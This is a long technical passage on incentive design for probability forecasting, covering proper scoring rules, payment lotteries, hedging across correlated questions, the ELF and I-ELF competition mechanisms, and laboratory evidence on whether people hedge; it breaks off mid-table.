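Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested this with two bags, each holding two chips. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held an unknown mix. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. Among people who chose a colour and made a single bet, 50% gave up the extra 20 cents to bet on the known bag. Other groups chose one bag for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, knowing that a random draw would decide which choice counted. Only 25–29% of them chose the known bag both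 times.

Paying for one randomly drawn bet lets ambiguity-averse people hedge against the ambiguity. Someone who bets on the unknown bag for both colours has a 50% chance of winning whichever chip comes out, because exactly one of her two bets wins and that bet is drawn for payment half the time. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices like this, while the other half treated each choice separately. Drawing the bet first and sealing the result in an envelope made no significant difference.

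The same thing can happen with forecasts. To leave out risk aversion, suppose the forecaster values money linearly. She can say only that the party's chance in the north is between 0.6 and 0.9, which puts its chance in the south between 0.4 and 0.55. Suppose also that she judges her answers by their expected score in the least favourable case, a simple model of ambiguity aversion. If the organiser asks only about the south, she reports 0.5 and is sure of 0.75 points. If the organiser asks about both states and draws one for payment, the least favourable case for the pair is a northern chance of 0.6, and her best reports are 0.6 for the north and 0.4 for the south. Adding the northern question has changed her southern answer from 0.5 to 0.4.

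Her answer of 0.4 is hard to call a lie, since it falls within the range she considers possible, but an organiser who compares forecasters given different sets of questions would misread it. No payment rule in this section prevents this kind of hedge if the forecaster treats all her answers as one decision. Asking each person a single question would prevent it, but would require many more people.

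### A lottery for each question

To remove the own-question distortion, an organiser can pay in chances of winning instead of money. Under the rule in Hossain and Okui (2013), *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the forecaster wins a fixed prize if her prediction error is smaller than a random number. If the error is (r − y)² and the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 − (r − y)², the quadratic score. With a prize of z, her expected payoff is

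v(0) + [v(z) − v(0)] × E[S]

Only two amounts of money can occur, so the shape of v between them doesn't matter. Her payoff is linear in the score, so she reports her belief.

With several questions, an organiser might run a separate lottery for each and let the forecaster keep all the prizes. Let D be the value to her of one more prize, given what she wins on the other questions. Her best report on question k is then

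r_k = E[D × Y_k] / E[D]

which is a tilted probability with prizes in place of points. If the questions are independent, D has nothing to do with Y_k and cancels, so honesty is best for any v. If they are correlated, D tends to be larger when her other forecasts have gone wrong, and the hedge returns.

The hedging returns in a stronger form. Suppose each prize is worth one unit of money, so that honest answers earn the same on average as before. The forecaster's best reports in the test case are now 0.866 for the north and 0.317 for the south, compared with 0.678 and 0.465 when the organiser paid for points. She hedges more because a whole prize is a bigger gamble than a fraction of a point. She has now bet against the party in the south, so she needs the northern prize most if the party wins there. In that case it has usually won the north as well, so she raises her northern report.

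### One lottery for all the questions

The organiser can remove both faults by running a single lottery for one prize, with the chance of winning equal to the average score. The expected payoff is then v(0) + [v(z) − v(0)] × E[T]/m, which is linear in the expected total E[T]. Correlation between the questions doesn't affect E[T], so honest answers are best for anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize. Drawing one question at random and running the lottery for that question alone gives the same chance of winning and may be easier to explain.

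The score has to stay between 0 and 1 to serve as a probability, so an organiser who wants to use the log score must first restrict the range of reports and rescale the scores.

The lottery also doesn't correct for a stake the forecaster has outside the questions. Tsakas shows that her reported odds equal her true odds multiplied by the value of the prize to her if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. Someone who believes 0.5 but would value the prize twice as much if the event doesn't happen therefore reports one third. To detect this, Tsakas proposes a follow-up question involving a coin flip and something that would make the event likelier, such as a donation to the party's campaign. The forecaster chooses between a flip that brings either both the prize and the donation or neither, and a flip that brings one or the other. Choosing "both or neither" reveals that her report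 was too high, and choosing "one or the other" that it was too low. A random draw must decide whether the forecast or the follow-up counts, because counting both would let her hedge one against the other.

The stakes per question are small here too. If a forecaster misreports one of a hundred questions by ten percentage points, her chance of winning falls by 0.0001, which is worth ten cents if the prize is $1,000. That may be enough to keep her honest, since lying gains her nothing, but it gives her little reason to do research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) analyses the problem for a risk-neutral forecaster and a capped payment. In one of its cases, research reveals the answer to each of n questions with probability 1/n. An average of separate scores then rewards research in proportion to 1/n, because she learns about one answer on average. If the organiser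 scores only the question she picks after her research, the reward doesn't shrink with n, since there is about a 63% chance that she has learned at least one answer. Such a score could also set the chance of winning a prize, but she would have no reason to take care over the questions she doesn't pick.

### Do people answer honestly when paid in chances?

The most serious evidence against lotteries comes from Danz and colleagues. They told participants the probability that an urn was red, asked them to report it, and paid them through Hossain and Okui's rule with an $8 prize. Participants who could see how each possible report would affect their chances of winning gave a false report 41.5% of the time, and when the true probability wasn't 0.5, their errors leaned towards 0.5. Participants who knew only that honest reporting would maximise their chance of winning gave a false report 21.7%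 of the time, with no lean towards 0.5.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the false reports, since participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some said they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth eight cents on average, and raises their chance of winning if the unlikely outcome happens from 36% to 51%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

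When forecasters are members of the public, it is reasonable for organisers to tell them that honest answers give the best chance of winning, and to offer the formula to anyone who asks. Of the 60 participants who had to ask for it, one did. This advice is less useful for professionals, who will work out the formula anyway. In some settings, organisers may not need a payment rule designed to reward honesty at all. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which such methods did not always produce better data than simply asking.

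Healy describes a format that requires less arithmetic from the forecaster. She fills in a list of a hundred choices, each between "$8 if the event happens" and "$8 with a k% chance", with k running from 1 to 100. The organiser draws one row and carries out her choice. She doesn't have to combine her own belief with the stated odds to get an overall chance, as long as she prefers a set of choices that is at least as good in every row. An organiser with many questions can draw one row from all the lists together. The incentive is weaker, however, because a ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point instead of one. Baillon and colleagues' ambiguity-averse participants also seemed to violate the condition on rows when they combined their choices.

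### Payments fitted to a known attitude to risk

If the organiser knows v, he or she doesn't need a lottery. Liu and Saona credit Fang and others with observing that, for a single question, the organiser can pay v⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose value to the forecaster is S. The forecaster then values the payment at v(v⁻¹(S)) = S and reports honestly.

This fails when the organiser adds such payments over several questions, because v applies to the sum. Suppose v is the square root, so each question pays the square of its score. A forecaster who believes 0.8 on one question reports 0.8. If the organiser adds a question about a fair coin, she reports 0.5 on it and scores 0.75 either way. Her utility is then √(S² + 0.5625), where S is her score on the first question, and her best answer to that question jumps to 1, even though the two questions are uncorrelated. Squaring the score had exactly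 offset her risk aversion, but the guaranteed payment from the coin question makes her less risk-averse, so the squared payment now makes her risk-seeking.

Applying the inverse to the total works. If the average score is A and the largest payment is z, the organiser pays

v⁻¹(v(0) + [v(z) − v(0)] × A)

Her payoff is then linear in A, so correlation doesn't matter. This payment is the sure amount she would value as much as the single lottery, and it costs less because the organiser doesn't have to compensate her for the lottery's risk. In the test case with z = 2, she earns 0.91 for honest answers if the party wins the north and 0.39 if it doesn't, or 0.81 on average. The lottery she values equally pays 1.59 on average.

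The payment keeps her honest only if v is right. If she is only half as risk-averse as the organiser assumed, the payment makes her risk-seeking. The tilted probability for the south, calculated at honest reports, becomes 0.535, so she would raise that answer. If she is more risk-averse than the organiser assumed, she would again use her answers as insurance.

Exponential values are a special case. Liu and Saona characterise every rule that is proper on one yes-or-no question for a forecaster with v(x) = −exp(−θx), where θ measures her risk aversion. Take any positive concave function G on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope g. The payment for a report r is

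−(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(y − r)]

The expression in square brackets is the height, at y, of the tangent to G at r. It also equals exp(−θ × payment), so she wants its average to be as low as possible. If she believes p, that average is the tangent's height at p. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the lowest possible height at p is G(p), which she gets by reporting p.

With c = 1 − exp(−θ) and G(r) = 1 − c + c × r(1 − r), the rule pays −(1/θ) ln(1 − cS), where S is the quadratic score. If the organiser adds these payments over all the questions, the forecaster's payoff is minus the product of the terms (1 − cS_k). When the questions are independent, the other questions' terms cancel, as they do for any exponential payoff, so honest reporting remains optimal after the payments are added, which is not true of the payments for the square root.

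When the questions are correlated, the terms don't cancel, and honest reports are generally not the forecaster's best choice. Each payment is worth the same to her as a separate lottery for one unit of money, so in the test case she gives the same reports as before, 0.866 and 0.317.

Liu and Saona prove that a fixed-payment rule that is honest for every θ can reveal at most which side of 0.5 the forecaster's probability is on. An extremely risk-averse forecaster cares only about the smaller of her two possible payments, so all reports strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same smaller payment. That leaves at most two distinct pairs of payments. Either her report makes no difference to her payment, or she gets a high amount if the outcome she called more likely happens and a low amount otherwise.

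Even that guarantee fails when scores are added up. Suppose the rule pays 1 for the correct side and 0 for the wrong one, and the party's chance in the south is 0.7 after a northern win and 0.1 after a loss, or 0.58 overall. The forecaster in the test case does better to call a southern loss likelier, because that insures her against being wrong about the north. The theorem doesn't apply to lotteries, because they don't make a fixed payment for each outcome.

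The table gives the results for all these rules, with the best reports in the test case. Her beliefs are 0.8 and 0.5.

| What the organiser pays | Own-question distortion | Cross-question hedge | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, in money | Remains | Remains | 0.678 | 0.465 |
| One random question's score, in money | Remains | Removed | 0.670 | 0.500 |
| A separate lottery for each question | Removed | Remains | 0.866 | 0.317 |
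| One lottery on the average score | Removed | Removed | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Inverse of v applied to each question | Removed if there is only one question | Remains | 0.866 | 0.317 |
| Inverse of v applied to the total | Removed | Removed | 0.800 | 0.500 |

### One prize and many forecasters

A contest with a single prize needs another step because the entrants' chances of winning must add up to one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly best, since it has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports to distinguish. Each entrant's chance of winning therefore has to vary smoothly with their score.

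Dividing each entrant's score by the sum of everyone's scores can reward misreporting, because the sum depends on the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both think the probability of yes is 0.8, and one reports 0.8. Their combined score is lower if the answer is no, so an extra point is worth more in that case, and the other forecaster does best to report about 0.70.

The paper's Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, subtracts instead of dividing. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i's chance of winning on question k is

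f_ik = 1/n + (1/n) × (R_ik − average of the other forecasters' R on question k)

Her chance of winning the contest is the average of f_ik over all m questions. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how she compares with the others. The chances can't be negative, because the difference in brackets is never below −1, and they add up to one, because the differences cancel. Drawing one question at random and then drawing the winner using the chances for that question is equivalent, because each question is drawn with probability 1/m.

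A forecaster's reports affect her chance of winning only through the sum of her scores, divided by nm. The other terms are a constant and her rivals' scores, which she can't affect. Those scores may well be correlated with the outcomes and with one another, but ELF only subtracts them, so they don't change how much each of her points adds to her chance of winning. Her best strategy is therefore to maximise her expected total score, which honest answers do under any correlation. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because there is only one prize, which she either wins or doesn't.

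In the earlier contest between a forecaster who believes 0.8 and a rival who reports 0.9, reporting more than 0.9 raised her chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8. Under ELF, an honest report gives her a 0.505 chance by her own estimate, and reporting 0.95 lowers it to 0.494.

Accuracy also has little effect on a forecaster's chance of winning under ELF. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so ELF is poor at picking out the best forecaster. Suppose an organiser applied ELF to log scores, with reports limited to between 0.001 and 0.999. The forecaster who believes 0.6 against a field at 0.5, and gains about two peer points per question, would raise her chance of winning by only 0.3% of its starting value. Since every entrant starts with the same chance, entering under two names would help her far more than research would, and an organiser has to prevent it. A variant called I-ELF finds the best forecaster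 more reliably but guarantees honesty only under belief independence.

If entrants value money linearly, the organiser can split the prize pool instead of holding a lottery, paying each entrant her chance of winning under ELF multiplied by the pool. The payments always add up to the pool, and honest answers stay optimal. If entrants are risk-averse, the organiser would need the lottery to keep honest answers optimal.

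### Asking for the joint distribution

Forecasters hedge because separate reports leave out how the answers are correlated. Asking for a probability for every combination of answers includes those correlations by turning the many questions into one question with many possible answers. But the payoff function is still nonlinear, so the own-question distortion applies to the combined question.

Suppose the organiser pays b times the log score of the combination that occurs, and the forecaster's v(x) is −exp(−αx). Her best report for each combination is proportional to her probability for it raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). If αb is 1, she reports the square roots of her probabilities, rescaled to add up to one.

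| Party wins | Belief | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| North only | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| South only | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Her answers imply a 0.69 chance in the north and 0.46 in the south. The southern figure has moved away from 0.5, just as it does when she hedges across separate questions.

A joint report is useful if the organiser knows αb. In this example, squaring the four reports and rescaling them recovers her beliefs exactly. Separate reports of 0.69 and 0.46 wouldn't be enough, because the correlation can't be worked out from them. Joint reports are also honest under a single lottery with a suitably scaled score, such as one minus half the sum of the squared errors over all combinations. (Healy's slides use a factor of m/(m − 1) for m possible answers instead of one half, which would make some of the chances negative.) But the number of combinations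 soon becomes unmanageable, so an organiser who needs only the separate probabilities has little reason to ask for joint reports.

### Keeping to a budget

Paying a fixed amount per point up to a maximum limits what the organiser spends, but it can reward hedging, because the cap makes the payoff concave even for a forecaster who values money linearly. Suppose ten questions all depend on one event to which she gives a 0.8 chance, and the organiser pays $1 per point, up to $8. Honest answers score 9.6 if the event happens and 3.6 if it doesn't, so she expects $7.12 after the cap. If she reports 0.553 on all ten, she scores 8 if the event happens and 6.9 if it doesn't, so she expects $7.79.

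The organiser should instead work out the highest possible total before the contest starts and set the rate to match. Ten questions can earn at most ten points, so a rate of 80 cents per point never costs more than $8. The payoff stays linear in the total score, so she reports 0.8, and the organiser pays $6.72 on average, which is less than under the cap. If the score has no limit, the organiser has to restrict which probabilities forecasters can report.

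If the organiser pays in money, a bigger budget can also lead a risk-averse forecaster to shade their reports more. With a single lottery, the organiser can raise the prize without changing the best report.

### A decision procedure

1. Find out what the forecaster gains or loses from the events themselves, including bets, shares and reputation. Drop the questions on which she has a large stake or find another forecaster, because none of the rules above corrects for it.
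2. Choose a bounded proper score, fix the weight of every question, and calculate the highest and lowest possible totals. Set the payment rate or the chance of winning from those limits, with no cap or floor to apply later.
3. If the forecaster values money linearly over the amounts involved, pay a fixed sum per point. The same goes for a program that trains a model on its expected reward, where a lottery would only add noise.
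4. If she may be risk-averse or risk-seeking and one forecaster's answers are at issue, offer one prize with a chance of winning equal to her average score. Don't run a separate lottery for each question unless she considers the questions independent.
5. If rules or custom forbid lotteries, estimate her v and apply its inverse to the total. If the estimate would be a guess, pay a modest sum for one random question and expect some shading towards 0.5.
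6. If several forecasters compete for one prize and honest answers matter more than finding the best of them, use ELF and check identities.
7. Estimate what an hour of research would add to her expected reward. If it's a few cents, ask fewer questions or pay more before trying a cleverer rule.
8. Try the rule and its instructions on questions with known probabilities, first singly and then in correlated groups. If people misreport the known probabilities, simplify the explanation before changing the formula.

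## Picking the best forecaster when questions are correlated

Some organisers run a contest to find a forecaster they can rely on later. Companies recruit from the top of Kaggle's rankings, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its best 2% the title of "superforecaster". These organisers need entrants to answer honestly and the most accurate entrant to win, and a rule that achieves one of these aims can fail badly at the other.

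A forecaster's accuracy is 1 minus the average of (p_k − θ_k)², where p_k is the probability she believes question k has of resolving yes and θ_k is the true probability. Nobody observes θ_k, but the most accurate forecaster has the highest expected total quadratic score, whether or not the questions are correlated. The organiser sees only one actual total per entrant, though, and if the questions are correlated, that total can be far from its expected value no matter how many there are.

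### ELF's ceiling

ELF, the lottery from the previous section, keeps honest answers optimal however the questions are correlated. More accurate entrants have a better chance of winning, but with n entrants no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time.

Adding questions doesn't make ELF more likely to pick the best forecaster. The 2018 conference version of *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* gives an example with two forecasters and a series of fair coin tosses. One forecaster reports 0.5 every time, and the other is always certain of heads. The first averages 0.75 points per toss and the second 0.5, so ELF picks the first with probability 62.5%, however many tosses there are.

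With one question and two entrants, this weakness is unavoidable. The extended version of *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that, under mild conditions, no rule that makes honesty the best strategy can favour the better forecaster more strongly than ELF does without sometimes favouring the worse one. Any improvement must come from combining many questions differently.

### A lottery for every question

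I-ELF (Independent-Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism) runs a separate ELF lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the coin example, the better forecaster has a 62.5% chance of winning each lottery. Over 100 tosses, she wins the most lotteries about 99.5% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster is deciding what to report on one question, and the organiser has already drawn the winners of all the other lotteries. Her report matters only if the last lottery can still change the result, and in that case she wants the best possible chance of winning it. She has no reason to try to help a particular rival, because her score changes all her rivals' chances equally. An honest report gives her the best chance, provided the question's outcome is unrelated to whether the last lottery can change the result.

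Belief independence guarantees this. It requires that learning the outcome of one question, or how her rivals answered it, would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the outcomes of the other questions or her rivals' answers to them. She can still believe that a rival is better informed than she is.

I-ELF needs many questions to find the best forecaster in a large field. Suppose one of 100 entrants is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. She has a 2% chance of winning each question's lottery, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 questions she will have two wins on average, but at least one of the other 99 will probably have four or more.

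### When the lotteries depend on one another

The 2018 paper also shows how correlation breaks the honesty guarantee. Suppose two forecasters both believe there is an 80% chance of a yes on many questions that all have the same answer. If both are honest, each has a 50% chance of winning overall. If one reports 1 on every question while the other stays honest, she has a 52% chance of winning each lottery if the answer is yes and a 32% chance if it is no. With enough questions, she is almost certain to win the most lotteries if the answer is yes, so her overall chance approaches 80%. That chance is about 52% with 100 questions and 72% with 1,000. Under ELF, the same misreport would lower her chance from 50% to 48%.

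Correlation can also distort a forecaster's answer to a question on which she has no strong view. In the earlier example of the northern and southern states, she gives the party a 0.5 chance of winning the south, which rises to 0.6 if it wins the north and falls to 0.1 if it loses there. Suppose she has reported 0.8 on ten questions that all depend on the north, her only rival has reported 0.5 on them, and one question about the south remains.

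The southern lottery decides the contest only if the two forecasters split the northern lotteries five each. This has about a 20% chance of happening if the party wins the north and 11% if it loses there, because a loss in the north usually puts her too far behind. She therefore gives more weight to cases where the party wins the north, and her best southern report is 0.54. With 100 northern questions it would be 0.60, since the southern lottery would then matter almost only if the party won the north.

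### Two rules called ELF

The name "ELF" has referred to two different rules. The 2018 version of *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* used it for the rule that counts lottery wins. The extended version renamed that rule I-ELF and gave the name ELF to the rule that averages the chances. When Frongillo and colleagues write in their paper on correlated events that ELF's honesty guarantee fails under correlation, they mean the rule now called I-ELF, so their claim doesn't contradict the proof that the current ELF is honest under any correlation.

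Frongillo and colleagues cite the extended version but appear to use "ELF" in its older sense. They write that ELF picks a good forecaster with high probability given enough events, which can't be true of a rule with a ceiling of 2/n. An earlier paper by three of the same four researchers, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), describes ELF as awarding one point per event and selecting the forecaster with the most points. The rule that fails under correlation is therefore I-ELF.

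### When no rule can find the best forecaster

If all the questions have the same answer, no rule can reliably identify the best forecaster, even if everyone is honest. The proof in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* uses one forecaster who reports 0.4 on every question and another who reports 0.6. Either could be perfect, since the true probability might be 0.4 or 0.6. The organiser sees only all yeses or all noes, and both outcomes are possible whichever forecaster is right.

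Let a be the probability that the rule picks the first forecaster when every question resolves no, and b the probability that it picks her when they all resolve yes. If the true probability is 0.4, the rule picks correctly with probability 0.6a + 0.4b. If it is 0.6, the rule picks correctly with probability 0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 − b). The two probabilities add up to 1 + 0.2(a − b), which is at most 1.2, so no rule can be right more than 60% of the time in both cases, however many copies of the question there are.

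Weaker correlation can make picking the best forecaster nearly as unreliable. As noted earlier, an honest forecaster who correctly believes that each of 100 independent questions has a 0.6 chance of resolving yes beats a rival who reports 0.5 on all of them about 85% of the time. If every pair of questions instead has a correlation of 0.3, and their shared yes rate follows a beta distribution, the honest forecaster wins a little under 60% of the time. Adding more questions hardly raises that figure.

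### The perfect forecaster who almost never wins

Frongillo and colleagues give a more surprising example. A fair coin flip sets a hidden probability to either 1/4 or 3/4, and every question then resolves yes with that probability, independently of the others. Before anyone knows the hidden probability, each question has a 1/2 chance of resolving yes. One forecaster reports 1/2 on every question. One of her two rivals always reports 1/4, and the other always reports 3/4.

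The perfect forecaster scores 0.75 on every question. If a share s of the questions resolve yes, the rival who forecasts 1/4 averages 0.9375 − 0.5s and beats her when s is below 3/8. By symmetry, the rival who forecasts 3/4 beats her when s is above 5/8. With many questions, s will be close to 1/4 or 3/4, so one of the rivals beats her.

Frongillo and colleagues write that she will "always" look worse than one of the two, which slightly overstates the problem. She comes first about 22% of the time with ten questions and about 0.3% of the time with 100. Extra questions normally help an organiser find the best forecaster, but here they make the organiser less likely to do so.

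I-ELF also fails, because in the long run the rival who happened to match the hidden probability wins 38.5% of the lotteries and the perfect forecaster wins only 35.4%. ELF gives the perfect forecaster the best chance of the prize, but that chance is only 35.4%, compared with 32.3% for each rival.

Answers can be very random overall and still give little basis for picking the best forecaster. In the random-bias example, each answer has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows the hidden probability, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. But only one event across all the questions separates the three forecasters, the coin flip that set the hidden probability. When each block of five questions repeats a single coin toss, the average is only 0.2 bits per question, yet picking the best forecaster is feasible because 500 such questions contain 100 separate tosses.

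It is also debatable whether the forecaster at 1/2 deserves to win. A rival who had found out the hidden probability would be the better forecaster, but would submit the same answers as one who guessed. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge this, and their guarantees assume that the true probabilities already reflect everything anyone could know. Election contests often raise the same question, because one result can't show whether the forecaster who called a national swing had insight or was lucky.

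### Choosing in proportion to an exponential

Frongillo and colleagues propose a rule from machine learning, called Multiplicative Weights, that gives up a little honesty in exchange for better selection. Entrant i wins with probability

exp(ηT_i) / [exp(ηT_1) + … + exp(ηT_n)]

where T_i is her total quadratic score and η is a small positive number that the organiser chooses. A large η almost always picks the highest total, and an η near zero gives everyone nearly the same chance.

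Metaculus' old prize formula had the same exponential shape, and it pushed forecasters who valued money linearly to report 0 or 1. The difference here is that η is much smaller. If η is 0.00125, one question can change exp(ηT) by at most about 0.125%. The exponential is almost a straight line over so small a range, so a forecaster's payoff is almost linear in her score on that question.

Consider a forecaster with a small chance of winning whose rivals all report 0.5, so that their totals are fixed. On a set of b identical questions, her best report r satisfies

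r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × exp[ηb(2r − 1)]

If η is 0.1 and a forecaster believes the probability is 0.9, she reports 0.907 on a question unrelated to any other and 0.957 on each of ten copies of the same question. The organiser can lower η to offset the effect of larger blocks of correlated questions, but this also makes the rule worse at picking the best forecaster.

Suppose 100 entrants forecast 300 independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.9. One entrant reports 0.9 on every question, and the other 99 report 0.5.

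| Selection rule | Chance that the best forecaster wins | Are honest answers optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Over 99.9% | No, even if questions are independent |
| ELF | 1.16% | Yes, under any correlation |
| I-ELF | About 2.1% | Yes, under belief independence |
| Exponential, η = 0.00125 | 1.06% | Nearly, if correlation is limited |
| Exponential, η = 0.1 | About 55% | Not exactly, and less so with larger blocks |

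A plain lottery would give her a 1% chance. In a contest of this size, the rules with strong honesty guarantees barely improve on that, even though her forecasts are far better. The last row is more encouraging. The theory proves only that no sensible report is more than 0.4 from the forecaster's belief at that η, but in the example with a belief of 0.9 and independent questions, the actual misreport was less than 0.01.

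### Limiting how far correlation reaches

To extend the guarantee to correlated questions, Frongillo and colleagues introduce a condition they call (b, c)-block correlation. Each question has a list of at most b questions, including itself, that may be related to it in any way. Learning the answers to all the questions outside its list must change its probability by less than c. The lists can overlap.

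In the election example, the races in one state go on the same list, because a local ballot measure could affect turnout in all of them. National issues connect races in different states more weakly, and c limits the strength of that connection. The random-bias example fails the condition for any c below 1/4 unless b is close to the total number of questions, because a modest sample of answers reveals the hidden probability.

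The condition limits misreporting in two ways. Once the answers outside a question's list are fixed, the remaining uncertainty involves at most b questions, which can change any total by at most b points. If η is small compared with 1/b, a point is worth nearly the same in all the remaining outcomes. The answers outside the list can shift the forecaster's belief about the question itself, but by less than c. Putting these together, Frongillo and colleagues prove that no sensible report is further from her belief than

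(3b + 1)η + c

for η below 1/(3b). A report counts as sensible if no other report gives her a better chance whatever her rivals do.

They then set η = ε/(80b) and require c to be ε/20, where ε is the shortfall in accuracy that the organiser will accept in a winner. When ε is 0.1, reports stay within 0.01 of beliefs if b is 1, and within 0.009 if b is 5.

### How many questions the guarantee needs

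With these choices, the rule picks a winner whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of questions is at least

400b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

The table compares this bound with those Frongillo and colleagues gave in 2021 for independent questions. All the bounds are for 100 entrants, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, which means the rule fails at most 5% of the time.

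| Rule | Assumption about the questions | Number that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total, if everyone is honest | Independent | 1,520 |
| Exponential | Independent | 166,000 |
| I-ELF | Independent | 444,000 |
| Exponential | Block correlation, b = 1 | 387,000 |
| Exponential | Block correlation, b = 5 | 9.7 million |

No ordinary forecasting contest comes close to most of these numbers. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions, and the Metaculus Cup has around 70. The standard of success is also loose. On questions with a true probability of 0.8, someone who always reports 0.5 is only 0.09 less accurate than a perfect forecaster, so choosing that person as the winner would still satisfy the guarantee. Lowering ε to 0.01 would multiply every number in the table by 100.

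But the bounds give a sufficient number of questions, which can be far more than necessary because it has to cover the worst case that their assumptions allow. Suppose each answer in a long sequence repeats the previous one with probability 0.6, a version of another of Frongillo and colleagues' examples. Keeping c below 0.005 requires lists of seven questions, which multiplies the bound by 49, to 19 million. Yet the variance of the number of yes answers is only 1.5 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent.

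A contest with 500 questions may therefore still identify a good forecaster, and the exponential rule may not need millions of questions in practice. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, an organiser with enough questions can find a good forecaster despite strategic behaviour and limited correlation. It also shows that the required number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, whereas the number for I-ELF grows slightly faster than the number of entrants.

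The rule assumes that every entrant believes the correlations stay within the same b and c, which is hard for an organiser to check. Frongillo and colleagues don't know whether the rule still works if an entrant wrongly thinks that all the questions move together. Such an entrant could have a strong incentive to report extreme probabilities.

Models that don't know they are in a contest have no reason to misreport, so a developer comparing them can skip the lotteries and pick the one with the highest total score. The developer still needs questions about enough separate events. Frongillo and colleagues raise the option of giving each block of related questions the same total weight, which would stop a single election with many questions from dominating the comparison.

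Asking the questions one after another can help more, if forecasters see each answer before making the next forecast. In the random-bias example, a forecaster who starts at 1/2 and sees three yeses should report about 0.73. However many questions there are, she finishes on average less than half a point behind the rival who guessed the hidden probability correctly. The rival will often still win, but by then their forecasts are almost the same, so the organiser loses little by choosing either.

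## Testing whether a forecaster is hedging

A record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't include what the forecaster believed, so a hedge can look just like a mistake. To tell them apart, an experimenter can use events with known probabilities, or vary the forecaster's incentives and see whether her forecasts change. Economists have done both in the laboratory.

### A chance to hedge in two games

Blanco and colleagues ran nine treatments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In the main comparisons, one group earned money both for their moves in a game and for their guesses about other players, so they could use a guess to insure against a move turning out badly. The control group earned money for only one of the two, drawn at random, at twice the exchange rate.

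In the first game, a player could take 10 points or trust a partner. If she trusted the partner, she got 14 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if not. She also guessed how many of the nine other people in the room would cooperate when trusted, and earned up to 15 points for her guess under a quadratic score. A player who trusted her partner could hedge against the partner not cooperating by guessing low.

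Each group had 30 people. In the group that could hedge, 16 people trusted their partner and guessed 6.13 on average, compared with 17 people and an average guess of 6.18 in the group that could not. Nobody mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterwards, but eight people in the group that could hedge said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk, which is own-question distortion.

This is weak evidence that people don't hedge. With so few trusting players, the difference between the average guesses would have had to be about 1.1 to be statistically significant, but in the cases Blanco and colleagues calculated, a moderately risk-averse player would lower her guess by at most one.

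The 2008 working paper also describes a version with 38 people that was meant to make the hedge easier to see. Blanco and colleagues replaced the partner with a stock that had a 51% chance of doing well, and asked how many of nine such stocks would do well. The best guess was five, and an investor could insure herself by guessing four. Of the 25 people who invested, two guessed four, but four guessed six, which only a mistake can explain. Among the 13 who did not invest, four guessed four and three guessed six. Since people made errors in both directions, the two apparent hedges were probably mistakes too.

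The second game made hedging much more obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they chose differently, the player who chose X got 16 points and the other got 14. Each also guessed her partner's choice and said how certain she was, which could earn her up to 15 more points. A player who chose X and guessed with full certainty that her partner would also choose X was sure to get 15 or 16 points in total.

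When given a chance to hedge, 13 of 40 people made a fully certain guess that insured their own move, compared with 12 of 74 in the control groups. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test). The written explanations are more convincing, since 15 of the 40 described the hedge, compared with two of the 74, and those 15 included 11 of the 13 who made it. The researchers concluded from this that hedging is a problem mainly when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive is strong.

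Some people who understood the hedge didn't use it, because they preferred to gamble. Others expected their partner to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y. The opportunity to hedge changed their answers even though they weren't hedging themselves.

In a further treatment, players could only name a letter, without saying how certain they were. The groups hardly differed, because deliberate hedges looked the same as random choices. When Blanco and colleagues added a safe guess in another treatment, hedging virtually disappeared, even though the hedge was still available and was the better choice. Under quadratic scoring, a report of 0.5 is also a safe answer, so some forecasters may settle for it and never look for a hedge across questions.

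### Bonuses, bets and larger payments

In Armantier and Treich's dice experiment in Ouagadougou, participants forecast 30 events, one of which, drawn at random, determined their pay. In the control group, a correct and certain forecast earned 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. In two other groups, participants also received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of that money on the event happening.

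The table gives estimates for the simplest events. The slope is how much the reported probability rose for each one-point rise in the true probability, near the probability at which the average report was correct. An honest forecaster has a slope of 1.

| Group | People | Probability reported correctly | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
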